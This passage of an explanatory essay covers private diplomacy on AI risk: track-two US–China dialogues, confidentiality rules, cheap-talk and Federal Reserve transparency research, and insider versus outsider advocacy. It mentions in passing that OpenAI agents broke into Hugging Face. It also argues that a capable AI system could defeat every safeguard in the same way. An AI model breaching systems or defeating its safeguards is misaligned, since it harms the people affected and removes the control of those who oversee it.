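# Quiet diplomacy by AI safety organisations with frontier developers and governments

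## What quiet diplomacy on AI risk is and who conducts it

Quiet diplomacy means using private contact, rather than public pressure, to try to change what a government or company does. People who fear severe harm from artificial intelligence (AI) often use it. On 16 September 2026, for example, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont held a private briefing for members of Congress at the US Capitol on the dangers of AI. Curi reported in *Scoop* (2026) a week beforehand that Sanders's guests were to be Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern neural networks; Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk; and Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent researchers who had investigated how AI agents from the company OpenAI broke into the software platform Hugging Face.

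The briefing was not a formal hearing, so nobody kept minutes or testified under oath, as HuffPost Greece pointed out in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026). Outsiders know about that hour only from what participants told reporters, and the reports differ on when Hinton said that Congress has "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to set limits. NDTV Profit, in *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026), reported that he said this in the briefing. HuffPost Greece and the Korean broadcaster SBS News, in *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실"* (2026), reported that he said it to the press afterwards. All three cite NBC News.

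One channel runs from safety experts to public officials. The Sanders briefing belonged to it but was more public than most. Charbel-Raphael (2026), co-founder of CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, writes in *The invisible side of AI governance* that about 70 per cent of CeSIA's work goes into private memos and letters, each for a single policymaker. A second channel runs from safety organisations to frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. METR, a research group that tests such systems, published the Hugging Face investigation, and work of that kind depends heavily on what a company agrees to show. A third channel connects experts from rival countries, above all the United States and China. These experts hold no government office or attend in a private capacity, and they report what they learn to officials.

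People in the field also distinguish insider work, which seeks influence through trusted private access to decision-makers, from outsider work, which seeks it through the press, campaigns, open letters and public criticism. Charbel-Raphael describes insiders as watching their language and settling for small improvements, and outsiders as freer to talk about extinction or loss of control in their own words. He calls both descriptions caricatures and warns that insider work is not always invisible. For example, when the campaign group ControlAI briefs a member of the British parliament, it uses private access, but fairly visibly. Hinton did both insider and outsider work in one evening, first in the closed room and then in front of the reporters outside it.

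### Tracks one, 1.5 and two

Diplomats call official talks between governments "track one". In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in such talks to set up an incident channel, a line through which one government can quickly warn the other of a serious AI incident. The Straits Times reported in *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that they would try to advance the plan at a summit of Asia-Pacific economies on 18 and 19 November.

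Track two diplomacy consists of talks between non-officials from rival countries who speak for themselves, often with their governments' knowledge. The American diplomat Joseph Montville coined the term in 1981. In track 1.5 talks, officials also take part, but in an unofficial capacity. According to the United States Institute of Peace's *A Primer on Multi-track Diplomacy*, this lets them go beyond government talking points and test ideas without fear that their remarks will become public. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) gives the example of a China–US dialogue on nuclear strategy that ran from 2004 to 2019 and included serving and retired officials and military officers, as well as think-tank experts.

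The line between track two and track 1.5 is not sharp. USIP defines track two by the absence of government participants, but Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) note in *International AI safety dialogues*, a handbook for organisers, that people in track two may have close professional ties to their governments. They expect Chinese participants to have closer ties on average than Americans. They describe the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which receives money from the central and municipal governments and also develops frontier models, as a quasi-government organisation. An American professor and a researcher from the academy can attend the same track-two meeting with very different ties to their governments. Anyone reading a statement from such a meeting needs to know about those ties, because the track number indicates only the participants' formal standing.

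USIP calls the ways ideas move from unofficial talks to official ones "transfer" mechanisms, and its examples include confidential briefings, memos, speeches and op-eds. Sarah Beran, the top China official on President Biden's National Security Council in 2022, described one case in KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026). China had cut off direct military talks after the Speaker of the House, Nancy Pelosi, visited Taiwan. The American side then used track-two meetings to float ideas about how the talks might resume, at what level and on what topics, before either government had to endorse them. Officials took the results back into formal channels and negotiated there, and in 2023 Biden and Xi agreed to restart the talks. Beran's account does not establish whether the talks would have resumed without the unofficial meetings.

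AI is now a common subject of such meetings. Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* cites a count by Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, of 12 track-two dialogues on AI between China and the West. Some have run for years. R. David Edelman had already spent seven years in one on AI and national security when he spoke about the subject in Brookings' *From Geneva*.

### What a channel can keep secret

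"Confidential" is a vague word for a meeting. A channel can keep four different things from outsiders:

1. **Content:** what people said.
2. **Attribution:** who said it.
3. **Attendance:** who took part.
4. **Existence:** that the meeting took place.

Keeping a meeting secret also means keeping its guest list secret, and keeping the guest list secret means concealing who said what, since naming a speaker reveals a guest. The content of the discussion can be disclosed while everything else stays hidden, or kept secret even when the guest list is public.

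The best-known arrangement is the Chatham House Rule, named after the London policy institute. Under the institute's wording, participants "are free to use the information received" but may not reveal the identity or affiliation of the speaker or of any other participant. People often remember only the part about the speaker. Guest and colleagues, for instance, recommend a "Chatham House" norm on who said what, then treat secrecy about attendance as a further choice for the organiser. The institute's rule covers both, so an organiser who wants to publish participants' names should settle that with them first. Other versions are stricter. *The Chatham House Rule*, published by the Estonian think tank ICDS, adds that nobody may divulge that the information came from that meeting.

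Chatham House says a meeting can be held "off the record" when the Chatham House Rule is not strict enough. The phrase commonly means that listeners may not repeat what they heard, even without naming the speaker. But people use it loosely, so two participants can leave the same meeting with different ideas of what they promised. It is safer to spell out the terms before anyone speaks.

A non-disclosure agreement is a contract in which one party, or each party, promises not to pass on information that the contract defines as confidential, usually for a set period and with exceptions such as facts already public or disclosures ordered by a court. Someone who breaks the agreement risks a lawsuit, whereas the risks of breaking the Chatham House Rule are a damaged reputation and not being invited back. The contract can cover any of the four items, including the existence of the contract itself.

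| Arrangement | Content | Attribution | Attendance | Existence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public hearing | open | open | open | open |
| Sanders briefing, September 2026 | secret, apart from what participants chose to tell | secret, with the same exception | largely open | open |
| Chatham House Rule | open | secret | secret | open |
| ICDS version of the Rule | open | secret | secret | open, but nobody may name the meeting as a source |
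| Expert dialogue with a readout and some published names | summary only | secret | partly open | open |
| Off the record | secret | secret | depends on the terms | depends on the terms |
| Non-disclosure agreement | depends on the contract | depends on the contract | depends on the contract | depends on the contract |
| Private memo to one official | secret | secret | secret | secret |

A readout is a short agreed account of a private meeting that the participants release afterwards. Guest and colleagues see it as a way to show that experts in both countries share a worry, though they concede that a readout without names attracts less attention. Their compromise is to publish the names of participants who gain from publicity, withhold the others, and say that the list is partial.

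It also matters who a channel keeps secrets from. Guest and colleagues think that organisers of US–China dialogues could not and should not hide the guest list from governments. They want to protect participants from public attacks for talking to a rival, because officials may avoid someone under such an attack even if they already knew about the meeting.

### Who takes part and what they want

Policy institutes such as GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, supply analysis. As a fellow there, Kimmel, a former US diplomat, asked two groups to rate twelve possible topics for official US–China talks by value and feasibility. One group had taken part in official dialogues under Obama, Trump and Biden; the other was doing track-two work on AI safety. Both thought cooperation valuable, but the veterans of official talks rated only two topics above 50 per cent feasibility, nuclear risk and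 the use of new models to fix vulnerabilities in open-source software. The track-two group was more hopeful on nearly every topic. The veterans may be too pessimistic because they have seen so many failures, or the track-two group too optimistic because it has seen so few. An official who hears only from track-two participants will probably get the more optimistic estimate. Institutes want their analysis to reach the few people who make the decisions, but in Charbel-Raphael's experience officials often want more modest help with this month's problem, in wording that carries no political risk.

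Former officials such as Beran know how a government reaches decisions and whom to call afterwards. Governments also find them convenient because a former official's suggestion is easy to disown. Beran is about to lead the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which runs several track-two dialogues.

Scientists bring technical authority. According to SBS News, Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. His case shows that a job at a company can keep a person from speaking openly in public. Lawmakers who give an independent scientist an hour get an explanation from someone with no product to sell.

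Evaluators such as METR test AI systems and want access to models and records that companies do not publish. In return, they can offer credibility. *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, an applied research project in Geneva by Ebner, Jamal and colleagues, surveyed experts on the actors in AI governance. Companies ranked lowest for trust, largely because of profit motives and a lack of transparency and accountability, although they hold the technical expertise and control the models. The experts placed most trust in academic researchers and civil society, but thought both lacked the power to shape outcomes. Evaluators and companies can therefore each supply what the other lacks, but this also gives a company a reason to want the evaluator's name more than the evaluator's findings.

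Convenors such as AI Safety Connect bring people together. It has organised large side events around the international AI summits, where policymakers from outside the field heard very blunt forecasts of catastrophe. Charbel-Raphael argues that this work is useful because the people who speak most candidly seldom have the time or standing to gather important people themselves. Convenors depend on funders, and Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a large one in AI safety. Guest and colleagues advise organisers to take money only from foundations without a strong party allegiance or a marked hawkish or dovish stance, since a dialogue that looks biased loses participants and readers. Funders mainly want to know that their money changed something, but private work leaves them little to inspect. Charbel-Raphael admits that even CeSIA's own website does not necessarily reflect what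 its staff do from day to day.

Governments have their own reasons to tolerate or use these channels. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former officials say that AI safety talks give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, which is closer to intelligence-gathering than to cooperation. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told KPBS that talks can provide a road map of the other side's likely reactions. Kimmel suggests that both governments may want official talks without any action, because a dialogue fills out a thin summit document, makes a country look responsible, or delays binding rules.

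### Gain and cost

Anyone who runs such a channel, or has to judge one, faces two questions: what does the confidentiality buy, and what does it cost?

The usual argument for privacy is that it brings access and candour. Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology who joined several track-two discussions on AI in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026, told KPBS that people there "can talk about sensitive issues more candidly" and feel no need to reach a consensus that would become public. Her account is first-hand, but outsiders have no transcript to check it against. Privacy also does not guarantee access. Sanders invited both parties to his briefing, but John Kennedy of Louisiana was the only Republican who came.

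Even supporters of confidentiality worry about its effects. Guest and colleagues recommend it for unofficial expert dialogues but warn that it "may reduce accountability in significant and harmful ways", and they think it may do more harm than good in meetings between governments. When a participant gives a private assurance, meaning a confidential promise about future conduct, there is no public text to hold them to. The more participants hide, the less outsiders can check what was claimed, promised or advised.

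Credit also becomes hard to assign. To show how much insider work matters, Charbel-Raphael lists more than a dozen turning points in AI governance and asks who was behind each one, including who persuaded Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, to take AI risk seriously. He writes that for many of them he does not really know, although he works in these circles and has access to private information.

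## What confidentiality does to candour

Samm Sacks found people more candid about AI in private meetings, and others have said the same of private talks for centuries. Meade and Stasavage recall in *The cost of central bank transparency* that James Madison thought secrecy was critical to the success of the US Constitutional Convention of 1787, because members would have hesitated to give their true opinions in public.

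A person who speaks in public usually has several audiences. If an official publicly tells a foreign expert that her government tests AI systems badly, the expert may offer useful advice, but her minister can read the remark in a newspaper. A private conversation excludes the minister. Whether the official is then more honest depends on what she wants from each listener, and economists have a small model of this problem.

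### Two listeners

*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) studies cheap talk, the economists' term for claims that carry no direct penalty, that nobody can verify and that do not bind the speaker. Much of what people say in confidential meetings fits this description. In the model, a speaker knows which of two states of the world is true, but two listeners do not. Each listener then picks one of two actions and wants it to fit the truth. The speaker cares about what both listeners do.

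In an invented example, a speaker who works for a frontier developer knows whether the company will delay its next model because of a safety fault. The listeners are an outside evaluator and the company's investors. If there will be a delay, the speaker gains v₁ when the evaluator believes the truth instead of the opposite. If there will be no delay, that gain is v₂. The corresponding gains with the investors are w₁ and w₂. A negative number means that the speaker would do better if that listener believed something false.

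A listener can rely on the speaker only if the speaker has no reason to lie in either state. Someone who would announce "no delay" whatever the truth conveys nothing by announcing it. The conditions for credible talk are therefore:

- in private with the evaluator: v₁ ≥ 0 and v₂ ≥ 0
- in private with the investors: w₁ ≥ 0 and w₂ ≥ 0
- in public: v₁ + w₁ ≥ 0 and v₂ + w₂ ≥ 0

The public condition adds the gains together because a single statement influences both listeners. Meeting a condition makes honest talk possible but does not guarantee it, because there is always another equilibrium in which the speaker says nothing useful and the listeners expect nothing useful.

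Farrell and Gibbons distinguish five cases. The numbers below are made up to produce one of each.

| Case | Evaluator (v₁, v₂) | Investors (w₁, w₂) | Sums in public | Where the speaker can be credible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | 2, 1 | 1, 3 | 3, 4 | everywhere |
| One-sided discipline | 2, 1 | −1, 3 | 1, 4 | in private with the evaluator, and in public |
| Subversion | 2, 1 | −5, 3 | −3, 4 | only in private with the evaluator |
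| Mutual discipline | 3, −1 | −1, 3 | 2, 2 | only in public |
| No communication | 3, −4 | −1, 3 | 2, −1 | nowhere |

Supporters of private channels have subversion in mind. In this case, the company would gladly tell the evaluator about the delay, since the evaluator can help, but not where investors could hear, because they would react so badly. Farrell and Gibbons mention summits between heads of state as a possible example, and write that if every statement there were public, the result might be "only vacuous posturing".

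The critics' argument fits the case of mutual discipline, in which a speaker can be believed in public but not in private. In this case, the company always wants the evaluator to think it is cautious and investors to think it is fast. Alone with either, it would say whatever pleased them, so neither has reason to believe it. In front of both, a false claim that helped it with one would hurt it with the other, so it does best by telling the truth. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a politician with liberal and conservative constituents, who cannot credibly claim in private to side with either group but may be able to in public.

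One-sided discipline is a milder effect, in which the presence of one audience makes the company honest with another. If the company spoke to the investors privately, it would hide a delay, so they would learn nothing reliable. When the evaluator is also listening, the company admits the delay to everyone, because it values the evaluator's help more than it fears the investors' disappointment.

The three conditions imply that a speaker who would be honest with each listener separately would also be honest with both together, because two non-negative numbers have a non-negative sum. The reverse does not hold, and subversion is the only case in this model where talk is credible in private but not in public. The result is fragile, though. *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences* (McLean, 2008), a thesis that extends the model from two types of speaker to three, finds further cases where the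 speaker can convey information in private but nothing they say in public is credible.

Farrell and Gibbons also leave out reputation. In a dialogue that runs for years, the same people keep meeting, and anyone caught lying loses the others' trust at the next meeting. Participants may therefore be more honest than the model predicts, provided that lies can be discovered.

### Playing to one's own side

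Negotiators have a second audience, the people they represent. In *Open-door or closed-door?* (2004), the political scientist David Stasavage models what happens when those people can watch, and argues that open bargaining leads negotiators to posture for them. The people at home cannot be sure that their negotiator shares their aims, so the negotiator shows loyalty by taking the position they like best, even if a more moderate one would get them a better deal. When bargaining is closed, the people at home see only the result, so a concession made along the way does not look like disloyalty. Stasavage grants that openness makes it easier to hold officials accountable.

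Negotiators may want to prove their skill as well as their loyalty. In Fingleton and Raith's *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At*, the people at home doubt their negotiator's skill, meaning the ability to judge what the other side wants. When talks are public, less skilled negotiators bargain more aggressively than they would in private, to hide their lack of skill from the people they represent. On this account, the audience can learn rather little from a negotiator's toughness in public.

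Both arguments fit how American officials used unofficial meetings to float ideas for restarting military talks with China. An official who proposed this publicly soon after Beijing had cut off the talks might have looked weak at home.

A laboratory experiment in Agranov and Tergiman's *Transparency Versus Back-Room Deals in Bargaining* points the other way. Subjects could send both public and private messages as they bargained. Where they had to compete for the favour of whoever held power, they used the private messages to make back-room deals. When the experimenters made all messages public, competition fell and outcomes became more equal. Without competition, subjects chose to communicate publicly anyway. Privacy helped the people who made the deals at the expense of those left out. The AI counterpart would be a group of safety organisations that all want access to the same developer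 and can each privately offer something in return.

### The tapes that the Federal Reserve kept

Researchers can rarely test any of this outside a laboratory, because secret meetings leave no record to compare with open ones. The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets interest rates for the US central bank, is an exception. Its 19 members are the seven governors in Washington and the twelve presidents of the regional Reserve Banks, and it usually meets eight times a year. All 19 speak at each meeting, but only twelve vote.

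Federal Reserve staff had taped meetings of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) since the 1970s to help them write the minutes. Members believed that staff then erased the tapes, according to *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018). Staff did record over them, but first they typed a nearly verbatim transcript and filed a copy. Most members learned of these copies in October 1993, while a congressional committee was pressing the Fed to be more open. Alan Greenspan, the chair, had warned Congress that publication would produce "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". The Fed nonetheless agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay and later extended the policy to new ones.

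This gave researchers transcripts of the same committee from two periods. Before November 1993, nearly every member expected their words to stay private. Afterwards, all of them expected the public to read the transcripts after five years. The members had neither requested nor expected the change, so it is unlikely to have been a response to a shift already under way in their discussions.

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, asked whether members became less willing to disagree with the chair. They studied meetings from 1989 to 1997, when Greenspan proposed an interest rate first, the others gave their views, and a formal vote followed. They used the transcripts to code whether each member voiced disagreement with the proposal. Controlling for economic conditions and the Fed's own inflation forecasts, they found that members were less likely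 to disagree aloud after 1993.

As a check, the study also looked at votes, which the Fed had published both before and after 1993. The new policy should therefore have changed what members said but not how they voted, and this is what the study found. Members also became less likely to argue against a proposal and then vote for it.

The data behind this line of research needed a correction. Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, first reported that 34 per cent of non-voting members and 28 per cent of voting members voiced disagreement with Greenspan's proposed rate between 1989 and 1997. After two other economists spotted an error, she revised the figures to 19.3 and 11.8 per cent. Since 7.5 per cent of official votes went against the proposal, the votes alone understated the disagreement in the room even after the correction. Meade wrote that the conclusions of her 2005 article still held. She did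 not discuss the 2008 estimates, which cover the same years, in her correction notice.

Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026) estimated the size of the effect in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, using 347 meetings that they coded from between 1970 and 2008. They counted a member as disagreeing if the rate he or she recommended was at least a quarter of a percentage point away from the chair's. Before the change, governors disagreed 29 per cent of the time. Afterwards that fell by about 10 percentage points, or about a third, while the regional presidents' rate fell by about 4 points. They warn that comparing the periods before and after the change does not fully remove the effect of a changing economy.

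### Publicity also made some members prepare

Hansen and colleagues thought that earlier researchers had studied only one of publicity's two effects. Publicity can make people conform (the "conformity effect"), but it can also make them work harder, because outsiders will later judge whether they knew what they were talking about (the "discipline effect").

The study covered all 149 meetings under Greenspan, from August 1987 to January 2006, about 5.5 million words in total. Each meeting had two main parts. In the discussion of the economy, members presented views they had prepared over several weeks, and the chair said little. In the discussion of policy, the chair gave his position first and members had to respond on the spot. Better preparation should therefore show up mostly in the economic part, and conformity mostly in the policy part.

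Hansen and colleagues measured what people said by counting things such as how often each member spoke and how much they used numbers. They also used latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that groups words that tend to occur together into topics and estimates how much of each statement is about each topic. This let them see whether a member covered many topics or few, and whose topics other members took up.

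A simple before-and-after comparison showed that the meetings became much less interactive and much more scripted and quantitative. But the economy had changed as well, so the study compared newer members with veterans at the same meetings. Veterans have less to prove, so if fear for one's reputation explains the change, newcomers should have changed more.

The less experienced members changed in both of the expected ways. In the economic part, they used more numbers and covered more topics than before, relative to their senior colleagues. In the policy part, they spoke up less often, kept to fewer topics and used less dissenting language.

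To compare the two effects, Hansen and colleagues built a measure of influence modelled on the method Google used to rank web pages. It records how much other members go on to talk about the topics a member has raised. After 1993 the newer members became more influential, particularly over what Greenspan talked about. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the discipline effect was at least as strong as the conformity effect. This reading is reasonable, but influence over topics is only indirect evidence that a member's contributions were worth hearing.

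Iaryczower and colleagues doubt that effort was the main explanation, since governors and presidents alike have large staffs to prepare them. They instead estimated whether members recommended the right policy, using a model of how members vote, what they know and how much they care about their reputations. Transparency did better overall and in recessions, while secrecy did better when the economy was booming. According to their estimates, transparency did better mainly because members who expected publication suppressed their personal leanings towards high or low rates to look competent and unbiased. The result depends on the model's assumptions. If it holds, members gave better advice while being less frank, which is a reason not to treat candour as good in itself.

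Woolley and Gardner instead measured the share of sentences containing words that signal reasoning. In LSE's *Enhancing the Fed's transparency didn't hurt its deliberations* (2017), they report that the share rose from 14.3 per cent before the change to 18.6 per cent after it. The rise began around August 1987, when Greenspan became chair, six years before most members learned of the transcripts, so openness did not start it. The choice of chair may affect deliberation as much as the prospect of publication does.

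It is also possible that the real argument moved elsewhere. Swank, Swank and Visser (2006), in *Transparency and Pre-meetings*, describe a committee of experts who want to look competent. Competent experts tend to agree, so open disagreement makes them look bad. If the public can read the transcript, the members settle matters informally beforehand and then show agreement in the formal meeting. Publication achieves nothing if everyone attends the pre-meeting, and if some members are left out, the decision rests on less information than it would have in a closed meeting. Swank, Swank and Visser think the Fed data broadly fit this account.

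Hansen and colleagues reply that the committee took its formal meetings seriously and had strict norms about disclosure. They concede that the chair used to visit governors one by one before a meeting. But they found stronger results when they looked only at the regional presidents, who worked in other cities and had fewer chances to talk privately.

Swank and colleagues also describe a way secrecy distorts decisions. Suppose three sceptical committee members will approve a change only if all three privately come to favour it. Outsiders who see a change will infer that the members agreed, and will think well of them. That gives the members a reason to approve the change when only two are persuaded. Something similar could happen in a closed AI dialogue. Releasing a joint statement makes everyone look wise and constructive, so participants may claim more agreement than they have.

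### From central bankers to AI talks

Open disagreement would probably fall in AI dialogues too if they were made public, and the fall could well be larger. FOMC members' words were published five years later, and most members risked nothing worse than looking foolish. A participant in a US–China dialogue may face a hostile headline the same week, or trouble with an employer or a government. Newer FOMC members reacted most, which suggests that junior staff and people early in their careers have the most to gain from a closed AI meeting.

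The Fed studies provide much less evidence about honesty between rivals. They measured how freely FOMC members, who were colleagues with a common task, disagreed with their chair, but not whether anyone told an opponent the truth. An American and a Chinese expert, or a developer and an evaluator, have interests that partly conflict, and meeting in private does not remove that conflict.

The discipline effect should concern organisers because participants have little reason to prepare for an AI dialogue that nobody outside will ever read about and that, unlike an FOMC meeting, usually has no decision to make at the end. One compromise, suggested by the two halves of the Fed's meetings but not tested there, is to ask participants for written technical papers, publish those under their names, and keep the discussion private. Participants would then have a reputation to protect when they prepare,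 and could still change their minds aloud.

### How many people can be in the room

A promise of confidentiality encourages candour only as far as people believe that others will keep it. An organiser can influence this mainly by choosing how many people will be listening.

Let B be what a speaker gains by being frank, C the cost to the speaker if the remark leaks, and p the chance of a leak. The speaker will be frank if

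B > p × C

With B = 1 and C = 20, p has to be below 1/20, or 5 per cent. Now suppose that each listener leaks with a probability of 0.5 per cent, independently of the others. With n listeners, the chance that at least one of them leaks is

p = 1 − (1 − 0.005)ⁿ

With 10 listeners, the chance of a leak is 4.9 per cent, just under the threshold, so the speaker is frank. With 11 it rises to 5.4 per cent, which is over the threshold, and the speaker says something safe instead. With 40 it is 18.2 per cent, and the expected loss from being frank is about 3.6, against a benefit of 1.

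These figures are also invented, and the answer is sensitive to them. If each listener has a 1 per cent probability of leaking, a speaker will be candid with at most five listeners. For the speaker to be candid with 40, each listener's probability of leaking would have to fall to about 0.13 per cent, or the harm from a leak to about 5.5. Rules against naming speakers reduce the harm, because a leaked remark does less damage when nobody knows who made it. Regular meetings with the same people may reduce the probability, because a person who leaks can expect not to be invited back.

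Decisions to leak are also less independent than the formula assumes. People tend to leak for shared reasons, such as anger at the same remark or a call from the same journalist. An unusually provocative statement, which is often what the organiser was hoping to hear, is therefore riskier than the formula implies.

The calculation can be applied to the model with two listeners. In the subversion case, the developer gains 2 by telling the evaluator about a delay and loses 5 if the investors find out. If the investors otherwise assume that there will be no delay, the developer will be honest as long as the chance of a leak is below 40 per cent. A speaker who would lose less if outsiders found out can be honest with a much larger group.

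### Franker and still strategic

Privacy removes outside listeners, but the speaker still wants something from the person in the room. Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss with two candidates for one promotion. If he tells both who will get it, the loser leaves. If he says nothing, both may think their chances are good enough to stay. They suggest that such a speaker might refuse to speak in public but still be willing to make meaningless statements in private. A developer that wants the goodwill of safety organisations and the confidence of investors is in a similar position. It can spend a lot of time in private meetings without telling anyone anything they can rely on.

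Suppose a company tells an evaluator in private that it will delay a model, but declines to say so publicly. This may be subversion, where the company is telling the truth and privacy made that possible. Or the company may have chosen a private statement because only a public one would have been credible. The evaluator cannot tell the two cases apart. Farrell and Gibbons ask what a listener should infer when someone says in private what they could have said in public, but they leave the question open because it needs a richer model than theirs.

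A listener can at least ask whether the speaker would have said the same thing if it were false. A company wants an evaluator to think it is careful whether or not it is, so a private assurance of care is weak evidence. Companies can also break such promises without outsiders noticing. An admission that makes the speaker look worse to the listener is better evidence, but it is not conclusive. An official may admit a weakness in the hope that the other side will admit a bigger one, and the admission may be true, exaggerated or agreed in advance with the official's own government.

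## Choosing between private and public advocacy

An organisation can make a request of a government or developer privately, publicly, or both. The choice depends mostly on how many people control the decision, whether the request is already politically acceptable, whether one bad meeting would end the organisation's access, and whether public anger would hurt the target.

How many people an organisation needs to persuade depends on the country. In France, Charbel-Raphael would rather talk to the two or three people in the executive who matter than try to persuade the whole parliament, because the European Union has already legislated on AI and the president and a few ministries decide most of what remains. In Britain, it makes more sense to brief hundreds of legislators, because ministers come from Parliament and backbenchers can sometimes force a government to act.

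A bad meeting does more harm when a campaign has only a few people to brief. Suppose that one briefing in ten goes so badly that the listener never agrees to another. A campaign that briefs 140 legislators would lose about 14 of them and have hundreds more to try. A campaign that briefs three advisers would have a 27 per cent chance of losing at least one (1 − 0.9³). The advisers probably know each other, so one bad briefing may end the campaign's access to all three.

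Political acceptability limits what even a sympathetic official can do. She can propose mandatory incident reporting if another government document already recommends it, but she cannot adopt a ban on superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) if her prime minister has rejected one. Campaigners call the range of policies that politicians can back without looking extreme the "Overton window", and moving it mostly takes public advocacy.

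Public anger matters most to people who need votes or customers. In Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, AI ranks as perhaps the fourth or fifth biggest driver of the voter backlash that gave Democrats at least 250 House seats in the November 2026 midterms. Members of Congress have good reason to notice that backlash. The backlash gives campaigners less influence over President Trump, who opposes binding AI rules and whose veto Congress could override only with 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House.

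### The case for insider work

Insiders can meet the same few people repeatedly, learn what those people need and make requests that have a real chance of passing. Charbel-Raphael thinks that campaigners for a moratorium neglect less demanding requests such as transparency rules, which would be meaningfully better than nothing. He also points out that the executive branch enforces the laws that parliaments pass and decides most questions that no law covers. The EU's AI Act, for instance, does not apply to military uses or to models that a company runs only internally.

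Companies seem to think decisions are made in meetings with ministers. In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, lgonza used British transparency records from late 2024 to the end of 2025 to count at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with industry and its allies, compared with about one for ControlAI. At the department responsible for technology, industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. Meetings do not prove influence, but ministers who hear mostly from companies will know their arguments better than those of their critics.

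Charbel-Raphael also doubts that awareness is what officials lack most. In his view, Anthropic's Mythos model, whose hacking ability alarmed governments, did more to raise awareness than any open letter, so outside groups may be more useful advising officials on what to do. He partly withdraws this point because the officials he meets have changed their minds about cyberattacks but not about biological weapons or loss of control.

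Part of the dispute is technical. Insiders tend to believe in defence in depth, where many imperfect safeguards together make disaster unlikely. If four safeguards each fail 20 per cent of the time, independently of one another, all four fail together 0.16 per cent of the time (0.2⁴), and adding a fifth reduces the risk further. But if a sufficiently capable AI system could defeat every safeguard in the same way, the figure stays near 20 per cent however many there are, and the small improvements that insiders win barely reduce the risk. Outsiders tend to expect this, which is why many of them want to stop development instead. Charbel-Raphael concedes that the calculation depends on independence, though he thinks audits, deployment thresholds and liability rules fail for fairly different reasons.

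### The case for outsider work

Outsiders can ask for things that officials cannot yet grant. Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI argues that when officials copy an insider's wording, it was probably already acceptable. If he is right, someone other than the insider had to make it acceptable first.

Public support may also last longer than private access, which can end when a government falls. ControlAI had briefed the British Prime Minister's office by May 2026, and in July Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer. Any political adviser who attended that briefing may have left with Starmer, while the legislators who had publicly backed the campaign kept their seats. But legislators can lose their seats at an election. lgonza notes that the Conservative Environment Network had more than 130 MPs at its peak and 49 after the 2024 election, so support concentrated in one party is fragile.

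Outsiders are also free to speak. People with a trusted channel to an official or company risk losing it by criticising them, so they may keep quiet even about matters that no confidentiality agreement covers. Charbel-Raphael warns that an adviser who never says what they really believe risks becoming a sycophant.

Some advocates argue that the field does too little persuasion of either kind. BlueDot Impact's *AI safety needs more public-facing advocacy* based its conclusion on about 30 interviews with people in the field, mainly in the UK. The best-known version of the argument came from the Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that lobbied Congress for strong AI safety laws. Its executive director estimated that US AI governance had three researchers for every advocate and called the ratio backwards, arguing that the main problem was developers' incentives and that overturning them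 takes political effort.

The Center had many examples of what officials did not know. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by García Martínez, quotes the Center's account of at least five congressional offices that were surprised to learn in December 2024 that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers, a gap that could be pointed out without new research.

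In two years, the Center's staff held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff and got changes into three draft bills. It closed in 2025 when it ran out of money. Its supporters blame funders who prefer research partly because bad advocacy can turn an issue partisan, whereas a bad paper wastes money. But former staff admit that the Center hired too quickly, lacked technical expertise and lost two founding team members to disagreements over direction. The closure is therefore little evidence of whether advocacy works. The ratio isn't conclusive either, since one researcher can supply arguments to a hundred advocates. García Martínez, an advocate herself, wants more money for advocacy but puts no particular weight on the ratio.

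### ControlAI's campaign in the British parliament

ControlAI combines the two approaches. Its staff meet legislators privately and then ask them to do something public.

García Martínez and her colleagues began briefing British parliamentarians in late 2024 with no contacts in Parliament. Usually two of them explained the risk of human extinction from superintelligent AI, answered questions and asked the parliamentarian to support a short statement. The statement cites the scientists and company heads who have called that risk a global priority, says that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems.

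Staffers and MPs who saw the statement early on told ControlAI that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", but ControlAI kept it. The first ten or so supporters were the hardest to get, and the next thirty or forty came steadily as the briefings continued. After that, supporters introduced their colleagues, meetings became easier to arrange and support grew faster.

By February 2026 García Martínez had held more than 150 meetings, of which 140 were first briefings. Of those briefings, 126 were with parliamentarians in person and 14 with staff alone. MPs made up 42 per cent of the sample, members of the House of Lords 35 per cent, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22 per cent. Over 100 parliamentarians had backed the statement by then, rising to 125 by 5 May.

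According to lgonza, about 48.5 per cent of legislators who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting. British constituents also used a ControlAI tool to send their MPs more than 10,000 emails, which produced an estimated five to ten signatures. About three staff members working face to face secured far more.

lgonza calls this one of the fastest campaigns of its kind in recent British history, after comparing it with eight others. The assessment comes from members of Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped to found, and they declare the conflict of interest. Their figures allow a simple check:

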